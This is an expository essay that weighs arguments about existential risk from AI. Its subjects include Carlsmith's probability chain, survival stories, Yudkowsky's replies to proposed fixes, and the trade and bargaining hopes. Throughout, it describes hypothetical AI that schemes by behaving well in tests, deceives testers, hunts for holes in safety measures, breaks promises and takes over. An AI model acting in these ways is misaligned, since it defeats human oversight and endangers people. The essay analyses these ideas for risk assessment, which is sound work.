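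Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares the argument to the creationist claim that evolution could no more produce a working protein than a tornado could assemble a Boeing 747. Mutations are random, but natural selection keeps the ones that work and builds on parts that already exist. Developers similarly start from human writing and earlier models. Gyges grants that this doesn't make the results good, since many human values are bad for humans, but says it means that careless people could cause a disaster, not that everyone is on course to cause one.

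One good reply to the parody is that networks often did memorise their examples until engineers found ways to prevent it, so the parody may describe a problem that people solved rather than one that never existed. Another is that the test sums resemble the training sums, whereas the worry is that a schemer would behave well in every test and differently when it had a real chance to take over. A good score on new additions is therefore weak evidence that a network isn't scheming. Carlsmith prefers the looser argument that there seem to be many ways for a machine to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope say that their parody defeats this version too. But before anyone had run the experiments, it would have been sensible to worry that networks would only memorise.

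A forum post called *counting arguments in ai safety* uses Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle from geometry, to illustrate a deeper difficulty. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line between two points on a circle is longer than a side of an equal-sided triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if you pick the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you pick its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint at random from the whole disc. "Random" has no definite meaning until you say how you choose. The same is true of a random goal, as it was of Alexander's bloxors.

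One commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of choosing goals, unless somebody built in a lot of specific information about what humans want. The post's author replied that, of all the possible strands of DNA that could produce something as clever as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet evolution easily gave mice legs, because legs are useful. Nobody knows whether training can make "don't kill us" as easy to get as legs. The author eventually agreed that counting possible goals gives some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the further the counting method is from how people actually train these systems.

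If we knew nothing about how a machine got its goals, the rarity of good goals among all possible ones would be alarming. But we know something about how machines are trained, and that should probably count for much more than the number of possible goals.

### What survives in everyday words

Ordinary reasoning is enough to show that a very intelligent machine need not be good and that power would be useful to it whatever it wanted. Someone who says "it would have no reason to harm us" is therefore assuming something about its goals. This means we can't rule out catastrophe, and none of the philosophers discussed here denies that.

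Formal work changed the claim that most goals lead to seeking power. Put plainly, the claim sounds like a prediction about any clever machine. The proven version is conditional. If a machine's goals are mainly about results, and staying on or gaining power lets it choose among more of them, then more of its possible goals favour doing so than not. This can be explained in plain words, as the machine with four endings shows, but probably no one would have found the conditions without the mathematics. The formal work distinguished staying on from having a choice, and having a wider choice from having control over other people.

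The argument that "most goals are dangerous, so a trained machine's goals will be" fails in both forms. Anyone arguing that catastrophe is more likely than not has to show that training tends to produce dangerous goals, and neither the theorems nor the number of possible goals can establish that. Gallow concludes that the dangers of AI are "not easily identified from the armchair". Anyone who expects harmless goals likewise has to show that training tends to produce them.

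## Adding up the steps

A case for danger can have six plausible premises and still have an improbable conclusion, because all six have to be true. Someone who expects catastrophe can instead list the ways humanity might survive and ask the optimist which of them will work. The two forms may contain much the same claims, but how worried people are afterwards tends to depend on which one they read.

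### Six premises in a row

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) puts a probability on every step of the argument. Cowen looked at it when he was asking for a formal model, and wasn't satisfied. The report is about AI systems that need not be superintelligent, but that outdo the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans to achieve objectives, and understand fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people.

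All the premises are about what happens by 2070, and each figure is the chance that its premise is true if the ones above it are. The last column shows how the total changes if we are almost sure that people will be able to build these systems.

| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 figure | Product so far | Product so far, starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a price someone will pay | 65% | 65% | 95% |
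| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 76% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 30.4% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 19.8% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 7.9% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 7.5% |

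Carlsmith rounds the 2021 total to 5 per cent, and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He treats these numbers as rough. Low and high figures for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

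The total is low mainly because of the two figures of 40 per cent. On the first, Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any circumstances, but that training hard against visible attempts to gain power might help a lot, and that ordinary tests would catch many problems unless the system was deceiving its testers. The second is the chance that humanity would lose power altogether once the machines had done a trillion dollars of damage, which is only about six times the damage done by Hurricane Katrina. He thought that things would already be looking dire by then, but that the world might well still stop the machines.

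### If the machines are nearly here

The premise about feasibility looks much safer to assume now than it did in 2021. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development considerably. The term means roughly that an AI company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

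Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. So the new forecast relies heavily on one uncertain number. Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had reported that their expectations had hardly changed. Some of the same forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had moved at about 65 per cent of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

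Ege Erdil, a researcher who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, expects a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters just mentioned, puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is sooner than it used to be, to judge by an earlier interview with Patel, which has a segment called "AGI will take another 3 decades". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work.)

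The difference between 2027 and 2040 does not matter much to Carlsmith's argument, because even 2040 is thirty years before his deadline and full automation is a good deal more than his premise requires. Someone who agrees with Erdil could therefore give that premise a probability of about 95 per cent. As the table shows, this raises the total only from 5.1 to 7.5 per cent. Even certainty about the premise would raise it to 7.9 per cent, so Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10 per cent probably also reflects greater pessimism about another premise.

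Companies already sell systems that make and carry out plans, so one could also raise the figure for incentives to 95 per cent, which would bring the result to 8.9 per cent. So a person can expect extremely capable AI next year and still think catastrophe is unlikely, if they expect developers to make it safe or governments to contain it.

This calculation assumes that an early arrival would leave the other premises unchanged, which is doubtful. When Carlsmith gave a figure of 40 per cent for the difficulty of building safe systems, he noted that fifty years was a long time to make progress. Researchers would have very little time if the machines arrived in 2027. He also points out that rapid progress leaves less time to notice and correct small failures before larger ones happen. If both figures of 40 per cent rose to 60, the total would be about 17 per cent. The higher figures are invented,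 but they illustrate that a short wait matters mainly because it affects our chances of making the machines safe.

Some specialists are fairly pessimistic about those chances. Paul Christiano, who invented reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks that if nothing slows down, there is a 1 in 3 chance of a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano also thinks that no current approach, used alone, has more than an even chance of keeping it under control. Combining several approaches might work better, but only if they didn't all fail for the same reason. Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion.

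### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start instead with the ways humanity could survive. They consider a simple argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects us to survive has to say which premise is wrong. They identify four main ways the argument could fail, which they call survival stories, and raise a challenge to each.

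In a "technical plateau", the science turns out to be too hard. The challenge to this story is that AI has improved predictably with more computing power, a great deal of money and talent is going into improving it further, and AI may soon speed up the work. The danger also may not require superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems in charge of factories and weapons might be enough. Critics say that current methods can't teach a machine to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train on. Even if they are right, this may only delay superintelligence by a few decades, and for the story to hold, the barrier would have to last for thousands of years.

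In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. A ban would require governments to agree that the danger is real, give up tempting rewards, and trust their rivals to do the same. One of the more plausible routes to a ban is an accident that frightens everyone but doesn't cause human extinction. The Hindenburg disaster helped to end the age of the airship, but cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. No technology in the encouraging examples has been held back for anything close to a thousand years.

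"Alignment" here means only that the machines have no reason to destroy us, so even a machine interested only in obscure mathematics might qualify. But companies want AI workers that will help them beat other companies, so the machines' work would involve some conflict with humans. The machines would also need electricity and computer chips, which people want too. And if a group of harmless machines left to explore space, AI companies would build others that were more useful to them.

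"Oversight" means that we can always detect a machine's plan to destroy us and disable the machine in time. Cappelen and colleagues object that every safety measure depends on something fallible, like an off switch that may not work or a human supervisor who may miss a warning. Better AI could help with safety, but new abilities may sometimes appear before anyone has worked out how to control them. If oversight went well for a while, developers would probably take that as permission to build something more powerful.

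Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. We can therefore multiply the chances of failure, taking each story on the assumption that the ones before it have already failed. Here are two of the examples that Cappelen and colleagues give, one for a person who gives every story an even chance and one for a person who has most faith in alignment:

| Survival story | Even chances: it works | Risk remaining | Faith in alignment: it works | Risk remaining |
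|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 50% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Cultural plateau | 50% | 25% | 20% | 72% |
| Alignment | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 36% |
| Oversight | 50% | 6.25% | 40% | 21.6% |

They also work backwards from the answer. Suppose you are 80 per cent sure that one of the plateaus will save us. To keep the risk of destruction below 5 per cent, you still have to be more than 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight will work if no plateau happens. This is a good way to find out how much an optimist has to assume. But the result is extremely sensitive to the probabilities you start with. Someone who gives each story a 90 per cent chance gets a risk of 1 in 10,000, and someone who gives each a 10 per cent chance gets 66 per cent.

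### Why the second list looks worse

A list of ways we might escape catastrophe feels more alarming than a chain of premises because it starts by assuming that we are doomed. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary on the paper, calls this a refreshing reversal of the usual debate, which takes our survival for granted. The reversal makes optimists spell out their assumptions, but it can't change the probabilities. In an appendix, Carlsmith rewrote his six premises as six reasons we might be fine and got the same 95 per cent chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe as before.

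The totals in the second list are higher largely because the question is different. Carlsmith asks about misaligned machines taking power by 2070. Cappelen and colleagues ask about the next few thousand years, and they include terrorists using AI to destroy us. If oversight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing disastrously each year, the risk is about 4 per cent by 2070 but 63 per cent over a thousand years. In reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues concede that nation-states also pose serious risks of causing extinction-level catastrophes over such a long period. That is reasonable, but it means a high probability over thousands of years is weak evidence that AI is unusually dangerous this century.

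The list may also omit a way for humanity to survive. The philosopher Leonard Dung describes a future with many superhuman systems, some of them misaligned and completely beyond human control, in which each may prevent the others from taking over. We would survive for roughly the same reason that no single human has managed to kill everyone. Cappelen and colleagues count this as an extreme case of oversight. Dung replies that the label doesn't matter if nobody had this future in mind when choosing a probability for oversight. If it had a 20 per cent chance of happening once the other stories had failed, the 21.6 per cent in the table would fall to 17.3.

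Dung proposes using both methods. A chain of premises tends to underestimate the risk because it leaves out other routes to disaster, while a list of escapes tends to overestimate it because it leaves out other routes to safety. The true risk should therefore lie between the two figures, and if the minimum comes out above the maximum, at least one of them is wrong. This is sensible as long as both calculations cover the same period and the same kind of catastrophe. But if the probabilities used are bad guesses, the results will be unreliable even if no route is left out.

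### How splitting changes the answer

Nate Soares of MIRI has a different criticism of Carlsmith's method, which is that you can make almost any claim look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. To eat breakfast tomorrow, for example, you have to wake up, get out of bed, find something to eat, have time to eat it, and so on. If you give ten such steps a cautious 90 per cent chance each and multiply them, you get a 35 per cent chance of eating breakfast. Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

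People make two mistakes when they multiply the probabilities of the steps. They are reluctant to give any step 99 per cent, so each extra step lowers the total even if it was practically certain. They also don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, then their training went wrong, the tests didn't catch it, and people didn't respond well enough to the warnings. We should be less confident that humanity can regain control in that world than we are when we consider the question today.

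Carlsmith knew about both problems and tried to check for them. He rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. If the number of steps had caused the low total, using fewer should have raised it. However, he admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent, so the check isn't independent. He also points out that merging steps can hide how many things have to happen, and that some conclusions do depend on a long series of events.

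Splitting can also make safety look unlikely. Suppose ten companies build superintelligence, each has a 90 per cent chance of making it safe, and one failure is enough to kill everyone. If the failures are independent, the chance that we survive is about 35 per cent. Whether this is a fair description depends on whether one failure would be enough or the safe systems could stop the dangerous one, and we can't settle that by arithmetic.

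Soares's criticism is a reason to distrust a low product, but it doesn't establish a higher one. That would require showing that particular steps are more likely than Carlsmith thought, or that several of them are really one question. For example, a single failure to understand what training does to a machine might make the machine dangerous, hide the danger from its testers and make it hard to stop. Those steps would then happen together or not at all, and people who consider them separately would probably underestimate the risk.

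### Do strong arguments have to be short?

One response to multiplying the probabilities of many steps is to demand an argument with very few. Logan Zoellner argued on LessWrong that a strong argument can be stated in a sentence or two, because each extra step is another chance to be wrong. If he is right, the usual case for AI risk is weaker because of its length.

Another member replied that an argument's length depends mostly on what the speaker and the listener already agree about. If you and I both know that the only bridge into town has collapsed, I can tell you in a few words that the shops will be empty. A visitor would need to hear about the bridge, the lorries that use it and the lack of an airport, but the longer explanation wouldn't make my prediction any less likely to come true. The member also pointed out that extra details often only clarify which argument somebody is giving,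 so the conclusion may still be true even if some of them are wrong.

Someone else in the discussion then distinguished the number of sentences in an argument from the number of assumptions it makes. How likely a conclusion is depends on everything that has to be true for it to hold, stated or not. Zoellner was therefore right to worry about long chains but wrong to measure them by the number of sentences. The replier had offered a short argument, roughly that AI won't have values friendly to humans because nobody knows how to give it any particular values. The critic answered that this left out nearly everything, including whether AI systems would have values at all and whether "human values" is a coherent idea.

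By this test, the four-sentence pitch in *KISS AI Safety* is longer than it looks, but Dynomight's argument about the thirty aliens really is short.

### Alexander's floor

Scott Alexander thinks the sceptic's best reply to the case for danger is to assume a series of delays. Smarter-than-human AI might take a long time to arrive, then to spread through the economy, then to become more powerful than we are. Together, these delays might put the danger more than a century away. But in his review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says it is hard to get the chance of "the full nightmare scenario" within a decade below 5 to 10 per cent.

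*The Basic Case For Doom* gives a 50 per cent chance that we build superintelligence in the next decade, 60 per cent that it has long-term goals, 30 per cent that we fail to align it, and 70 per cent that it then kills everyone or does something similarly bad. Multiplied together, these give 6.3 per cent, almost exactly what he predicts.

It isn't difficult to get a total below 5 per cent, though. Someone who thinks we have a 15 per cent chance of failing to align the machine, instead of 30, gets about 3 per cent, and that disagreement doesn't require any strange ideas about probability. One reader of the same essay gave less than a 10 per cent chance of a transformative superintelligence in the next decade, which would bring the total down to about 1 per cent. The reader's estimate is hard to defend now that even Erdil gives 20 per cent before 2029. But even with Carlsmith's 2021 estimates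 for the later premises, the total is below 5 per cent if you think there is less than a 63 per cent chance that anyone can build such systems within ten years.

Alexander's range also depends on the number of steps. A total between 5 and 10 per cent needs a typical probability of roughly 47 to 56 per cent for each of four steps, or 61 to 68 per cent for each of six. People who are unsure about every step and put each one near 50 per cent will therefore get a total close to his range with four steps, and well below it with six. A reasonable chain of steps can therefore give a total below 5 per cent, though this doesn't show that the risk is low.

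He is on firmer ground about delay. The chain he describes relies on every stage taking decades, and current forecasts leave much less room for that. He is also right that it takes a lot of confidence to make the danger negligible. To get a four-step argument down to 1 in 1,000, you would have to give the steps an average of about 18 per cent each, and most people who look at them one by one don't find them that implausible. A risk of even 1 per cent that everyone dies would be worth a great deal of effort to reduce, and ordinary uncertainty about each step is usually enough to produce one. (Whether governments should act on such rough figures is a separate problem, discussed above.)

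The same arithmetic makes near-certainty of catastrophe much harder to justify. To reach 50 per cent with Carlsmith's six premises, you need an average of about 89 per cent for each. To reach 90 per cent, roughly the figure that MIRI's leadership gives if governments don't step in, you need an average of about 98 per cent, which requires more than finding each step plausible.

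## The claim that the hard part is why fixes fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the danger is plain and that most of the complexity comes from answering proposed fixes, or suggested reasons why people could build superintelligence safely. He doesn't reach near-certainty by multiplying the probabilities of six premises.

If he is right, a reader with no technical training can follow most of the case, since the objection to a simple suggestion can usually be explained simply. But the conclusion then depends on every fix failing, including those nobody has thought of yet.

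### The rocket, the probe and the code

Yudkowsky's 2016 answer to Bryan Caplan already has this shape. The three claims he asked Caplan about are there to show that a problem exists. Yudkowsky then gives four reasons why a moderate effort may not solve it:

- A rocket puts far more stress on its parts than a bridge does, so the habits that keep bridges standing won't keep a rocket from exploding. Superhuman intelligence would strain today's methods in a similar way.
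- A space probe on its way to Neptune has to work first time. Engineers can send it new software, but only while its antenna works. If a superintelligence has a fault in the part that lets people correct it, they can't correct that fault either.
- Cryptographers assume that a clever opponent is looking for holes in their codes. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might look for holes in its safety measures, and when people block one harmful plan it might find another very like it.
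- Companies have strong incentives to make today's systems work, but those incentives don't force anyone to solve the harder problems of later ones.

Caplan had argued from humanity's good record with earlier dangers. Yudkowsky accepted the record but thought a known cause should count for more than a trend. If telescopes showed a giant asteroid heading for Earth, nobody would expect gravity to change so that living standards could keep rising.

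He was less sure of disaster than he later became. He wrote that a good outcome would require him to learn some new fact, but that "it wouldn't be extremely surprising".

### Caplan's reply

Caplan accepted that AIs are not automatically nice, and his whole response to instrumental convergence was "Agree". He disputed the claim about speed, because he thought the economist Robin Hanson had won a long debate with Yudkowsky about whether AI would improve suddenly. He said he would be grateful to see self-driving cars within ten years. (Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities.) He also complained that almost anything is a "possibility", and wished that Yudkowsky had given a probability and a date.

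His main objection was that the conclusion didn't follow. He called "not automatically nice" a "flimsy reason to worry", because no creature, group or species is automatically nice, including humans. The argument needed a stronger premise, that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found this plausible, but only because governments would build nasty AIs on purpose, and that scared him no more than nasty governments already did. Because human error and passion have played such a large part in nuclear politics, giving AI a bigger role there made him slightly less worried.

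Caplan was right that a step was missing, but his one-word agreement committed him to more than he seems to have noticed. The claim he accepted included the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which takes people apart for their atoms. Nobody would have built that machine to do harm. Since Caplan agreed that it would be dangerous, he can't also say that danger comes only from governments that intend it, unless he thinks that makers will reliably choose better goals or that no such machine will become powerful.

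The reader never mentioned the rocket, the probe or the codes. He stopped following the argument before it reached the fixes. He is only one reader, but he was clever and willing, so his response is some evidence against the view that the danger is plain and the hard part is understanding why fixes fail.

Yudkowsky later made the division even sharper. In *AGI Ruin*, a long list of difficulties on MIRI's website, he calls the basic argument "extremely simple": we will probably soon build AIs far smarter than us, and that seems very dangerous. Most of the other entries contradict specific beliefs. For example, some people suggest building only a weak and therefore harmless AI. Yudkowsky replies that a sponge is harmless too, but building one won't stop another company from building something lethal six months later.

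### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

The 2024 essay on sunlight challenges one hope that is popular among people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They say the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would not need Earth and would leave it alone.

Suppose it surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. Earth will freeze unless the machine leaves a gap. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance *D* to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*D*². Earth blocks a disc with an area of π*R*², where *R* is its radius. With a radius of 6.4 million metres and a distance of 150 billion metres, Earth's share is

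π*R*² / 4π*D*² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Yudkowsky points out that the same share of $170 billion, the fortune of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, is about $77. Arnault could send you $77 without noticing, but you shouldn't expect him to.

The comparison is only about whether being rich is enough to make someone generous. Arnault would spend $77 if he wanted to, and his fortune has little to do with whether he wants to. Conversely, Yudkowsky argues that a machine that wanted to keep us alive could do so even in a very small solar system. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

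The remaining question is why a machine would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky answers that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This is a good reason not to count on a few easygoing machines, but a weak one for expecting a Dyson sphere because, as Grace argued, buyers may not want a maximiser.

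### Hotdogs, horses and upkeep

Perhaps we could trade something for the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if Arnault would pay that much for a cookie, he won't pay it to you while he can buy one for less elsewhere.

People who hope for trade often cite the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo explained two centuries ago. According to this law, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns:

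| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hotdogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. To make one more hotdog, Freedonia has to give up 2.25 buns, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5, so both sides gain at any price between those two. Here the price is two buns per hotdog.

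If Freedonia were a million times faster at both jobs, the ratios would stay the same and Sylvania would still save five hours. But Freedonia would save only about four thousandths of a second, and it might lose more than that by reading Sylvania's order.

The law of comparative advantage also compares trading only with being left alone. The forum post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that Ricardo's model assumes each side owns itself and can walk away. The post describes an alternative version in which a dictator has conquered the other country. The dictator would still give each country the work it is relatively best at, but whether the conquered people live well depends on what the dictator wants.

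The post corrects Yudkowsky's wording but supports his conclusion. He had written that the law doesn't imply that Europeans could become richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land. It does imply this if the alternative is no contact, but the Europeans might have become richer still by taking the land. In the hotdog example, trade saves Freedonia one hour. If seizing Sylvania's fields would save three, the law gives Freedonia no reason to hold back.

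Even without theft, the weaker side might not earn enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* says that "comparative advantage alone doesn't mean you get to eat." Ricardo's arithmetic depends on the assumption that the workers will go on existing. Suppose a horse eats £10 of hay a day and does £15 worth of hauling. Then lorries arrive, and the same hauling is worth £4. The horse may still have a comparative advantage in jobs that would waste a lorry's time, but nobody will spend £10 to get £4 of work.

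Some writers on economics think people would do better than horses. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AI and can specialise in what they are relatively good at, which is plausible but "not a mathematical deduction". Its sequel, *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025), addresses the objection about horses directly. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* expects people to keep the work that needs judgement, but warns that the law of comparative advantage does not show who gets most of the benefit.

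This optimism depends partly on humans owning the AIs and spending the profits on things that other humans make. The owners would have an income even if nobody needed their labour. So the optimists may be right about wages if people are still in charge, but that wouldn't help anyone facing a superintelligence that owned itself.

### A little kindness

Readers of the sunlight essay soon pointed out that Arnault does give money away. One put his charitable gifts at around $100 million, so anyone who predicted that such a rich man would give something to the less fortunate would have been right. Another observed that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which is easier to grant than a request for a random present.

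An AI would give up very little by sparing us, and that helps both sides of the argument. It makes the hope for a spontaneous gift look silly, but it also means that a machine would hardly have to care about us at all to let us live. Paul Christiano made the second point in reply to Nate Soares of MIRI, who had responded to a list of similar hopes in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Christiano guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and we spend far more than that on things like respecting gods who we're fairly sure don't exist.

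Soares conceded that his post argued only that an AI with no interest in us would kill us, and that a separate argument had to show that the AI would have no interest. He thinks that making a superintelligence care about us even slightly would be almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem, and that an AI might care about something "kinda like humans" and build that instead. Slight concern also might not be enough to keep us alive. As one reader pointed out, an AI willing to pay a dollar for your survival is no help if air, food and sunlight cost more than a dollar.

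In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research guesses that there is an 85 per cent chance that an AI which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. It guesses that this motive would be too weak to save us about one time in five, for example because the AI might be in a hurry or several AIs might be racing to build industry as fast as possible. That gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is enough. After adding other dangers, such as killing during the takeover itself, Redwood estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction and that about half of all people would die. One reader who shared many of these intuitions put the chance of the AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

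These are guesses about the psychology of machines that don't exist, and I don't see how anyone could settle them by plain reasoning or calculation. They show that a takeover needn't mean extinction, though it would still be an existential catastrophe in the wider sense.

### Bargaining with the machine

People could also try to make a deal while the AI is still weak enough to switch off. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, imagines a company whose AI knows that a reckless rival will finish its own superintelligence in two months, which would kill both humanity and the first AI. The company offers to let its AI grow in return for a good future for people. Both would benefit, and the AI might even mean what it says.

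But the company can't tell. Yudkowsky and Soares compare its position to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. You should buy only if the chance that the car works is above 80 per cent, and the salesman's assurance doesn't help if a dishonest salesman would say the same. If he can also see that you know nothing about cars, he has good reason to show you a broken one.

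MIRI had studied a precise version of this problem, using programs that could read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. MIRI proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if their code is quite different. So two superintelligences that could read each other's minds might make a binding deal. Humans can't read an AI's mind that well, so the supplement's conclusion is the same as the simple answer, that the machine wouldn't keep its word.

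A stranger bargain needs no promise from the AI. If humanity survived, it could one day run many simulations of AIs that had just taken over, and reward the ones that spared people. A real AI that couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation might spare us as a precaution, since doing so would take few of its resources. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) defends a plan of this type and traces the idea to a message by Rolf Nelson in 2007. Soares has argued against it at length. The plan might fail because a superintelligence could be much better at spotting simulations than we are at making them, which few readers could judge for themselves.

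A more ordinary reason for an AI to trade is to avoid a fight. One critic of the sunlight essay argued that people fight back when someone tries to kill them, that laws get in the way, and that an AI known for slaughtering weaker parties might worry other AIs. If the AI gains almost nothing from our atoms, even a small fight might not be worth it. A defender replied that a superintelligence would invent microscopic machines able to kill everybody before a fight began. The critic thought that earlier inventions would have given people defences by then. The argument about trade has become an argument about nanotechnology and about how many powerful AIs there will be.

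### Round the circle

Yudkowsky expected objectors to move to a new hope after he answered the last one. When he explained that superintelligences wouldn't give up sunlight for no reason, people answered that the machines would love us like parents. If he had started by explaining why they wouldn't love us, he says, somebody would have told him that the solar system is large. By the third hope, the objector has returned to the first. He asks people to decide whether one step is valid before moving to the next, even if they still disagree with the conclusion.

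This is good advice for anyone who treats each hope as a guarantee and drops it the moment it fails. But someone can reasonably have several hopes at once without being sure of any, since only one has to work, as with the four survival stories. They can also reasonably move from one hope to the next, provided they lower their confidence each time a hope turns out to be weaker than they thought.

Sceptics can make the same complaint about the other side. The critic who raised the losses from fighting said that the sunlight essay never showed that AIs wouldn't trade with us. A defender answered that you could "trivially fill in the rest" from Yudkowsky's other writing, but the critic disputed exactly the parts that needed filling in. A reader commenting on Soares's post noticed a shift from arguing that AI would kill us to arguing that the outcome would be terrible even if it didn't.

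Writers are entitled to answer one bad argument at a time, and Soares said repeatedly that he was doing only that. The shift matters more when the public hears a stronger claim than the writer is defending. Carl Shulman, a researcher who broadly agreed with Christiano, objected that many people take Yudkowsky and Soares to be saying that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. If the evidence supports only a disastrous loss of control, they should say that instead.

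### Lists with different endings

Stuart Russell wrote a list very like Yudkowsky's in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article based on *Human Compatible*. He answers a series of reasons for not worrying, most of them from AI researchers, some in a sentence and others with a comparison. One reason is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. He replies that nobody was worried about arithmetic. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, so by that standard we aren't smarter than chimpanzees, but that doesn't protect them from us.

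Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that if we saw an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, we wouldn't wait until 2068 to do something about it. To people who think a clever machine would find the right goals by itself, he points out that a self-driving car doesn't start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. (His answer to people who would simply switch the machine off belongs with the off switch.)

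These replies are plain and mostly convincing, though the one about the car is less convincing now. Nobody types in the goals of a model that has learned from human writing and then from people's approval, as someone types in a car's destination, so the reply may not apply to such a model.

Russell concludes that the risks are "neither minimal nor insuperable". He blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective that they can't specify completely, and he wants engineers to replace that model. He and Yudkowsky reject many of the same hopes in much the same way but come to very different views of our chances, so these refutations can't be what makes Yudkowsky nearly certain.

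John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote a series called "Why Not Just" about suggestions from people who already take the danger seriously. In *Godzilla Strategies*, he considers using one AI to watch another, having two AIs debate, or asking a fairly trustworthy AI to help design a stronger one. He compares these proposals to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Japan. One monster may be much stronger than the other, the two may make a deal, or the balance between them may be bad for Tokyo.

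This picture assumes that the helper is a monster. In *Utilizing AI for Alignment*, Eli replied that researchers already use AI whenever they search the web for a paper, and should keep using it as it improves. Another reader argued that hundreds of poor safeguards might add up to decent odds. If a hundred safeguards each had a 1 per cent chance of stopping a disaster, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 63 per cent. But a clever opponent would look for a weakness they all shared, and if it found one, the hundred might protect us little better than a single safeguard.

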